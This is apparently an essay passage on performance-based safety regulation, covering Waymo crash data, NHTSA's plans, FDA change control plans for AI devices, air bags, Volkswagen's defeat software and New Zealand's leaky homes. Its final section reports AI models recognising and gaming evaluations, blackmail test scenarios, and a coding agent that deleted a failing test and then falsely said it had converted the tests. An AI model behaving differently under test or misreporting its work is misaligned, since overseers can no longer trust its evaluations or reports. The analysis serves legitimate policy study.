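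The comparisons use quite different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area. They also counted fewer Waymo crashes because they excluded trivial ones. Across all cities, the two methods give different rates for both human drivers and Waymo, but nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. A regulator who set a limit in crashes per million miles would first have to make all of these choices.

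Some of the results are weak because they rest on little data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Their data included only three crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with anything from a rate 62% lower than human drivers' to one almost four times as high. Waymo's much larger dataset now includes nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers.

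The injury figures slightly overstate Waymo's safety, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had no occupants. This cannot explain most of the difference, since crashes that set off an air bag have also fallen by 82% in Waymo's data, and air bags go off in empty Waymos too. The comparisons cover only surface streets in cities without much snow. IIHS president David Harkey said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

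Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. That evidence does not apply to Tesla or Zoox, whose cars use different software. Crash rates also miss bad driving that does not end in a crash, such as when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance without hitting anyone.

### After a software update

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would give less certain results and that most of the miles are recent. This is a sensible way to measure how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is a less reliable guide to the safety of a newly installed version.

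Judging a software update by its crashes can take weeks or months. Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Its human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, so a new release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. The same test for fatal crashes, using the figures from Teoh and colleagues, would take about 35 weeks, and a company may replace the software several times in that period.

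Showing that a release is no worse than the previous one is much harder. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. To show that it had not fallen below that record, a new release would have to drive roughly the same distance without such a crash. That would take Waymo well over a year, and a smaller company even longer. The safer the software gets, the longer it takes to learn from crashes that a new release is worse.

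Waymo therefore uses other evidence to decide whether to release an update. It tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and makes a safety case, then uses the later crash record to check whether this process works. Evidence about how the company tests its software thus remains the most relevant after an update. That is an argument for regulating management as well as performance, particularly because Waymo writes the criteria itself.

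A change in where the cars drive can have the same effect as a change in software. Waymo suspended its freeway service and recalled thousands of vehicles after some of them drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports. Its cars had already driven hundreds of millions of miles, nearly all on surface streets, with little sign of the problem.

### The crash-reporting order

Most of this research depends on NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or an advanced driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Before that, NHTSA learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to report them.

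In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds to exclude the kinds of crashes it had seldom followed up. From then until the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its contacts with companies under the revised order had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls, a respectable result for an enforcement tool. NHTSA is now writing a proposal to make the reporting requirement a permanent regulation.

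The order works less well for measuring safety, because it does not require companies to report how far they drive. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to count, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. Of the companies they studied, only Waymo published enough data to allow the comparison. Companies also filed duplicate reports, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents, and they blacked out parts of nearly every narrative. Teoh and colleagues recommended requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, which would improve the order with little extra work because companies already know the figures.

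*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for automated and human drivers. This allows it to include every company that files reports. But a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so the method cannot show whether any company's automated driver is safe.

### Objective, practicable and repeatable

NHTSA began developing ADS performance requirements in March 2026. According to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would account for where each ADS is meant to drive, and NHTSA would also choose metrics to predict and track the safety results of each competency.

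The Safety Act requires objective standards, so NHTSA cannot easily copy the British benchmark or the UN safety case. American manufacturers have to certify their own vehicles, but two honest reviewers could disagree about the same safety case. NHTSA can recommend less objective methods in voluntary guidance, and it is updating its 2017 guidance to cover safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour around emergency responders.

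Scenario tests fit the Safety Act best, but each of the three adjectives is hard to satisfy. An objective test needs a pass mark, so someone has to decide how many seconds or metres separate caution from obstruction. If a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb, for example, a car that stops and waits forever is safe but useless, and one that stops abruptly may get hit from behind.

These tests are hard to repeat because the software responds to everything it senses. A tester can push a brake pedal with the same force every time, but cannot easily make an ADS approach a dummy at exactly 40 km/h. If the ADS detects the parked van and slows down early, the planned conflict never occurs. Slowing early may be good driving, but the tester has to decide whether to record a pass or run the test again. The car also may not drive itself on a test track that is not on its map, so NHTSA would need the manufacturer's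 help, as it expects to need for some brake tests.

A standard can practicably include only a limited number of tests, because rain, darkness, road layout and the behaviour of other drivers combine into far more situations than anyone could stage. A developer who knows which situations NHTSA has picked can tune the software to them. The tests also have to suit different services. A robotaxi that operates only in Phoenix, for example, does not need to drive on snow. But if the choice of tests depends on how the manufacturer describes the service, the manufacturer has some control over how difficult they are.

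NHTSA is researching ways to make such tests more manageable. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described work on objective methods for selecting scenarios, on simulation, and on augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a physical test so that a car can react to a virtual pedestrian. It is also developing independent trip recorders, which would let it gather evidence about real driving without relying on the company's sensors.

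In July 2026, NHTSA announced a project called ASCEND (styled "A2SCEND") to speed this up. The project will run for three years with $5 million in funding, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA's partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineers' society whose defrosting procedure is in FMVSS 103. Experts will gather data and help develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles.

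The announcement does not specify a test method, but SAE has already published some of what one would need. SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines metrics for how well an ADS drives. It does not cover cybersecurity, maintenance, dealings with passengers, or what the ADS does when it can no longer continue driving. *EV Design & Manufacturing* describes a separate SAE programme's process for setting safety targets from recordings of ordinary human driving. Researchers could, for example, measure the gaps that people accept when they turn across traffic, and the target could require an ADS to leave at least as much room.

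This would give NHTSA numbers based on something better than a guess. But the recordings would show a range of human behaviour, and the median driver and the careful driver leave different gaps. NHTSA would still have to decide which driver to use as the standard. Britain described that driver in words, whereas NHTSA would have to choose a percentile. That choice is about acceptable risk, and a consortium run by an industry standards body should not be the only one to make it.

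The agenda scheduled the first request for public comment for October 2026. NHTSA would then have to propose a rule, take comments again and issue a final version. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison said that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. ASCEND, a three-year project, runs until about the middle of 2029, so meeting that goal would mean writing the rule before the project ends. The 2022 rule on occupant protection took two years from proposal to final text, even though NHTSA already had the crash tests for it. A first standard that covers a few competencies, such as stopping for school buses, seems achievable by January 2029, but one that covers driving in general does not.

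A narrow standard could still have wide legal effects. The agenda classifies the planned rule as deregulatory because it would replace a "patchwork" of state requirements with a uniform federal approach. Under the Safety Act, a state generally cannot keep its own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. If NHTSA's first tests were easy to pass, they might displace stricter state rules.

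### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress could settle some of this by statute, and has been trying to since 2017. That September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate never did. House members took up a new version in February 2026. It has sections on updated or new safety requirements for vehicles with an ADS, testing, vehicle security, and the ban on disabling required safety equipment. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

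After NHTSA's July warning, other members of Congress introduced legislation in response to robotaxis that got in the way of fire crews and ambulances. It would require emergency hotlines, a means of keeping vehicles out of marked areas, and enforceable performance standards for operators (Holland & Knight, 2026). Congress could write the hotline requirement, which is a design rule, in a paragraph, but someone would still have to devise the tests for the performance standards.

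## Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Congress has already told an agency to write performance standards for a whole industry, in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk. Makers of low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, only had to follow general rules on matters like labelling and manufacturing. Makers of new high-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, had to show the FDA that each product was safe and effective before selling it. For medium-risk devices, Congress wanted the FDA to write performance standards for one type of device after another, but the FDA finished almost none of them.

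### From performance standards to special controls

The procedure was slow. For each type of device, FDA had to let manufacturers argue that the device belonged in another class, then invite outsiders to submit an existing standard or offer to draft one. After that, it had to propose a rule, take comments and issue a final version. NHTSA has a few dozen standards to maintain for one kind of product, but FDA had put hundreds of device types in the medium-risk class. Even working quickly, FDA would have needed decades, and many of the early standards would have been out of date before it wrote the last ones. Nothing forced FDA to hurry either, because manufacturers could sell medium-risk devices while they waited for a standard.

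In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress stopped expecting a standard for every type of device. FDA can now choose "special controls" to suit the device, such as a performance standard, a guidance document, a patient register or monitoring after sale. A special control can therefore be a design rule, a performance rule or a management rule. Since 1997, FDA has also been able to recognise standards written by outside bodies, and manufacturers can declare that their devices meet those standards.

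FDA issued a mandatory standard in 1997 for the wires that connect patients to monitors, apparently the only one it has completed under the 1976 law. Several children had died after someone plugged the wires attached to their bodies into a power source. The standard requires connectors that cannot make contact with a live socket. A rule was easier to write for these wires than for most devices, because the hazard was simple and an inspector could check a connector in seconds.

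### Equivalence to an older device

Without standards to test against, FDA mostly compares new medium-risk devices with old ones. A manufacturer files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after a section of the law, and names a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. FDA clears the new device if it is substantially equivalent to the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question and leave it as safe and effective. A device without a suitable predicate needs full premarket approval or, if its risk is low or moderate, can use the De Novo route, in which FDA classifies it and sets special controls.

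To find an exempted car equivalent, NHTSA compares it with a standard or with vehicles that meet the standards. FDA compares a new device with a particular older product, called a predicate, which may never have had much evidence behind it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* criticizes the 510(k) route for letting gaps in evidence pass down a chain of predicates. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that the process focused on equivalence rather than safety, and noted that FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a full approval.

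The comparison also ties new products to old designs. A manufacturer that copies an existing device can reach the market easily, while one with a very different device may have to run trials or persuade FDA to create a new category. The old product works somewhat like the written specification in a design rule. It is less restrictive than requiring a fire door to be made of oak, since the law allows new technology if the manufacturer can show that it performs as well. Over several generations of predicates, though, small permitted differences can add up to a device that has little in common with the first one.

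### The Therac-25

One such difference was the removal of a safety mechanism from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the United States as equivalent to older machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three died from the radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

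The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with roughly 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a metal target, which a turntable moved into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired while the turntable was in the wrong position, it hit the patient directly. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, including protective circuits that shut off the beam if the settings did not match. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for many of the checks.

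In Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to electrons. She finished the correction within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software did not register the change. The beam fired at X-ray strength with no target in its path. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero, and because the counter could not go above 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

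The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that students who typed odd sequences into a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses. The hardware had been preventing overdoses, so nobody had known about the error.

That makes the Therac-25 the strongest case for requiring a mechanism, because the same mistake killed people on the machine without the interlocks but only blew a fuse on the machine that had them. A performance test would probably have missed both faults. The machine had treated many patients correctly, and to trigger a fault, a tester would have had to correct an entry within eight seconds or fire on exactly the wrong pass. AECL's safety study also missed the faults, putting the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. After the Tyler accidents, AECL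 first had hospitals disable the cursor-up key. Under pressure from the FDA, it later made permanent repairs, including a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

A rule based on this case could require a circuit, separate from the treatment software, that cuts off the beam above a set dose. The manufacturer could design the circuit and would not have to use fuses like the Therac-20's. But such a rule would only work for a known hazard that a simple device can measure, so it would not help when an algorithm overlooks a tumour on a scan.

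### What a change control plan contains

Software that reads scans also changes more often than a radiation machine. Manufacturers retrain it as they collect more data, and they ordinarily need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required another review, manufacturers would save up improvements or abandon small ones, and hospitals would keep using a worse algorithm.

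A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review such changes before the manufacturer makes them. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA authorised along with the device. Section 515C covers all kinds of devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, deals with those that use AI.

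The plan begins with a description of the modifications. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each with a reason and a way to test it. The manufacturer has to state whether people or software will make the change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves as they see new data, and suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates may do.

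Next comes the modification protocol, which covers four matters for every planned change:

- how the company will collect data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people and software that train the model
- which parts of the algorithm it will retrain, and what will prompt the retraining
- how it will measure performance, including the statistical tests and the pass marks
- how it will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results

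The tests should compare the updated device with both the original and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, a series of updates could all pass even if each made the device slightly worse. If an update fails for a reason the company cannot resolve, the company must record the failure and not implement the update.

The last part, an impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It must also cover their combined effects, since two updates that are harmless separately may interfere with each other.

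An authorised plan is binding, although FDA's guidance is not. A significant departure from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate which changes need a new submission.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
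| Skin lesion software | More phones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example shows that FDA expects manufacturers to follow the protocol exactly. The manufacturer made a planned change but could not use the agreed method for deciding which answers were right. The other excluded changes give the device a new purpose, a new type of input or new users. By law, a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA thinks most changes to the conditions or patients the device is for would be too hard to judge in advance.

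Each plan in effect contains a performance rule for one product, which the manufacturer drafts and FDA approves. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, compares the process to software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved". FDA therefore does not have to write one test that suits every manufacturer, which it tried and failed to do after 1976. NHTSA's operational authorizations also let terms change with the software, but NHTSA has to decide on each expansion, whereas FDA approves the test once. The disadvantage is that the company writes its own test, so FDA's reviewers have to be good enough to notice if it is too easy.

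Section 515C also limits how far changes can spread through chains of predicates. Manufacturers must compare a new device with the predicate as it was before any changes made under the predicate's plan. But if the predicate's manufacturer later gets clearance for the updated version, that version can become a predicate too. FDA does not intend to re-examine updates made according to the plan, so a change whose results it never reviewed can still enter the chain.

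### Updating a lung-scan algorithm

FDA's feeding-tube example uses placeholders for its pass marks, with the manufacturer retraining its algorithm to raise sensitivity "from x% to z%". Actual numbers are available for an update to Fibresolve, an algorithm that reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. FDA authorised Fibresolve through the De Novo route, together with a change control plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, report how the company tested the second version.

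The first version used only the scan. For the second, IMVARIA trained an additional neural network on the scan plus the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with that of the original. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the algorithm found, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it correctly identified as not having the disease.

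| Measure | Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Change in sensitivity | Less than 10 points worse | – | 3.6 points better |
| Change in specificity | Less than 10 points worse | – | 1.4 points better |

The second version passed and needed no new submission. It found three more cases and raised three fewer false alarms, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the plan required only evidence that the update was not much worse, which is easier to get than proof of an improvement.

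A sensitivity floor as low as 30% can make sense because FDA authorised Fibresolve as an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests. A correct positive result might spare someone a lung biopsy, and doctors can still investigate further after a negative one. IMVARIA also had to show that sensitivity was statistically above 30%. With 83 cases, the algorithm has to find about 33 of them, or 40%, to meet that requirement at the usual 5% significance level. The second version could therefore have done hardly any worse than the first and still passed.

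Each version found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, a weakness that the overall figures don't show. A minimum for overall performance gave IMVARIA no reason to fix this, and a company could meet such a minimum by improving only on the easy cases.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, and no patient in the test set was in the training data. But the test set loses value with each use. If a company tries many candidates on the same 300 patients, it will eventually find one that happens to do well on them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not an independent validation. One reuse probably does little harm, but a plan that allows updates for years should eventually require fresh test cases.

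### Evidence from devices in use

Most AI devices do not have a change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA finished its guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have grown since.

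Recalls of AI devices are uncommon. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to FDA's recall database and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls between them. Of these recalls, 43.4% began within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. The paper's breakdown of causes leaves only two recalls that could have resulted from changes made after sale. That is mildly reassuring about updates, but manufacturers reported the causes themselves, and the count excludes software fixes not labelled as recalls.

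In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. This gap overstates the effect of a study on recalls, because the devices also differed in other ways. For instance, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures.

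Neither study compares devices that have change control plans with those that don't, so nobody can yet tell from recalls whether the plans are safe. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a problem. Doctors may not notice that an algorithm misses slightly more tumours than it used to, whereas a broken infusion pump sounds an alarm. Performance can decline even if the software stays the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses plans for detecting such drift. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that FDA also asked the public that September how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

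### Changes that nobody can list

Devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers, are much harder to fit into a change control plan, and FDA has been cautious with them. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it called the first clearance of medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The model has a narrow role, collecting information such as blood glucose readings and carrying out insulin instructions set by a physician, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device*. Keeping the dosing rules outside the model limits what an update to the model can do, much as the Therac-20's interlocks limited what its software could do.

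On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on less constrained devices. The paper states that it is not guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the difficulties, including open-ended inputs, variable outputs, and changes to models, prompts and safeguards over time.

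The first part of a change control plan fails if the manufacturer can't predict what an update will alter. In FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer retrained its monitor to recognise instability and found that it could now also predict it. The plan didn't include that ability, so the manufacturer needed a new submission to advertise it. Replacing one general-purpose language model with another may change thousands of abilities, some for the worse, and nobody could list them all beforehand. A manufacturer could write "install a better model" in its plan, but FDA would be approving the change without knowing what it would alter.

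The protocol is hard to write too, because no single measure of a conversation is equivalent to sensitivity. FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would go through standard tests of skills such as recognising an emergency or staying within its role, and manufacturers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a clinic but nobody acts on its output. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests and compare the scores. FDA could then approve a test without a list of changes, although the results would cover only the skills tested. If the test questions are public, the new model may also have been trained on them, which would make its scores too high.

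A change control plan also depends on the manufacturer controlling when the software changes. Many companies build devices on another developer's model, which that developer can update without asking them. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes, and advises manufacturers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice. A fixed version helps only until the developer retires it. FDA is considering a voluntary "master file" in which model developers would confidentially describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates. A developer with millions of other customers has little reason to take part. Device makers would still have to demonstrate safety themselves, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

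FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a device, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw. Innolitics also stands to gain clients if devices become cheaper to bring to market. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the current quality rules require new testing when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change that would trigger testing.

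Monitoring works best for errors that are frequent, quick to show up and reversible. If a device gives slightly worse advice about a rash, clinicians who review a sample of its answers should notice before many people are harmed. But a sample may miss the occasional case where the device tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, and that patient may die before anyone reviews the conversation. The trade therefore seems reasonable for low-stakes advice but much less so for emergencies, where FDA would need strong evidence before sale or a limit outside the model. FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, by its 19 October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

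## When passing the test does not show that a system is safe

A product that passes a test may still be dangerous in use. The test may leave out some of the people the product affects, as happened with American air bags. The product may behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Or the rule may describe the required result so loosely that nobody can check it until the damage appears, as happened with New Zealand's houses. These cases are well documented, and tests of AI models can fail in all three ways.

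### Air bags and the missing dummies

The 1977 version of FMVSS 208, the standard on protecting occupants in a crash, required cars to protect people in the front seats without their having to do anything. Carmakers could choose the method, either air bags or seat belts that fastened themselves. A car passed if the forces on a dummy stayed below set limits when the car hit a solid barrier at up to 30 mph (48 km/h).

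Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and occupants could easily detach most of these belts permanently. In 1981 NHTSA decided that the rule might save few lives as a result, and repealed it before it took effect. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. The Court said that if the belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring air bags. The government reinstated the choice of methods in 1984, but in 1991 Congress passed a law specifically requiring air bags. Carmakers then had to follow both a design rule that required the bag and a performance rule that set the crash test.

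The dummy in that test represented an average-sized man without a seat belt. A bag has to inflate very fast to catch such a man at 30 mph, and it pushes hardest as it starts to inflate. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), everyone killed by an air bag had been very close to it when it started to inflate. Eighteen were infants in rear-facing seats directly in front of a passenger air bag. Most of the older children were not wearing a seat belt and slid forward when the driver braked. Most of these crashes happened at fairly low speeds, and the passengers would probably have survived if the bag had not gone off.

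| Seat | Estimated lives saved, 1986 to March 2000 | Confirmed deaths caused by air bags, to April 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | 4,496 | 60 |
| Front passenger | 807 | 98, including 92 children |

Air bags saved about 34 people for every confirmed death they caused. The ratio was about 75 to one for drivers but only eight to one for front passengers, and nearly all the passengers they killed were children. An outcome rule that counted only total deaths would not have revealed this problem either. NHTSA had considered the risk to people sitting too close to an air bag before the 1990s, but its crash test did not include anyone sitting that close.

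NHTSA began with warning labels and a campaign to put children in the back seat. In 1997 it also let carmakers use an alternative test so that they could quickly fit less forceful bags. Air bags in 1998 models caused 0.48 deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models over a similar period on the road. Some of the drop came from parents moving young children to the back seat. In cars with passenger air bags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% to 90% between 1995 and 1999.

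The 2000 rule added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. Carmakers could make the passenger air bag switch off when it detected a young child, or make it inflate gently enough to pass a test with a child dummy against the instrument panel. They did not have to start phasing in these changes until September 2003, almost 12 years after Congress required air bags.

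Adding dummies also raised the problem that protecting some occupants might endanger others. Several safety groups wanted to keep testing with unbelted adult dummies at 30 mph, while carmakers argued that this might force them to make airbags more powerful again. NHTSA did not know whether carmakers could protect unbelted adults at that speed without endangering children. It chose 25 mph for the time being and planned several years of research before making a final decision.

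### Volkswagen's diesel software

The nitrogen oxide limit for Volkswagen's diesel cars was a precise number for a pollutant that harms people's health, and a laboratory could measure it well. But about 590,000 of the cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, had software that detected an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions on the road of up to 40 times the limit for cars with 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times for those with 3.0-litre engines.

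Software can detect a standardised laboratory test because the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, unlike on any real journey. The fixed sequence also makes the test repeatable, so abandoning it would make the results less fair to manufacturers. A regulator can keep the test and add a less predictable one on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their results prompted the questions that led regulators to Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the law in September 2015, and announced a week later that it would screen for such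 software.

Volkswagen broke both the emissions limit and the Clean Air Act's existing ban on devices that defeat emissions controls, and for years regulators detected neither breach. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Together, these payments come to about $7,300 per car, on top of a separate multi-billion-dollar settlement. A penalty this large should deter other companies, but only if they think someone will measure their cars' emissions on the road.

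### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code in January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted to help the economy by making it easier for builders to innovate and work efficiently. The code required buildings to provide adequate resistance to moisture from outside but gave no precise test of what was adequate.

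Builders did innovate, and many put up houses with small eaves and smooth cladding fixed directly to the timber frame, which was often untreated. Rain got in behind the cladding and could not drain away, so the timber rotted. A wall could look sound for years while it rotted, so builders had put up thousands more houses the same way before anybody understood the problem.

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the resulting liability at NZ$11.3 billion (cited in Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012, *Weathertight buildings*), about 6% of the country's annual output. According to *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, this was the lowest of several estimates. The highest, NZ$33 billion, assumed that 110,000 homes would cost an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace.

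In a 2003 article, the political scientist Peter May argued that performance rules give builders flexibility but must also hold them accountable for the result, and that New Zealand had not done enough to hold them accountable. Inspectors had to judge whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for decades, and by the time a wall rotted, the company that built it might no longer exist.

*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that policymakers confused risk with uncertainty. An insurer can price a known risk, such as the chance of a house fire, but nobody had a record of how the new walls performed, so insurance and lawsuits could not identify and price the main causes of leaks in advance. Local authorities applied the code separately, and what they learned did not quickly enough reach the people who could change the code.

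The performance code was only one cause. During the 1990s, the officially accepted methods came to include untreated framing timber, so some builders made mistakes by following approved instructions. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the regime that New Zealand adopted in its place in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

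Developers of frontier AI test their models before release with questions and staged tasks, and some laws now require them to. But people use a general-purpose model in far more ways than anyone can test. For example, Anthropic's tests of its Claude models for extreme misbehaviour, such as blackmail, were all variations on three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic did not publish the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation.

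The required result can also be vague and slow to appear. People want a model to be honest about its work, but a user may not discover a false report for months. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives the example of an AI agent that deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The user might not learn the test was missing until the program broke.

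The closest parallel with Volkswagen is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 records of AI systems at work came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

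Those scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. The scores are also reliable only if the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

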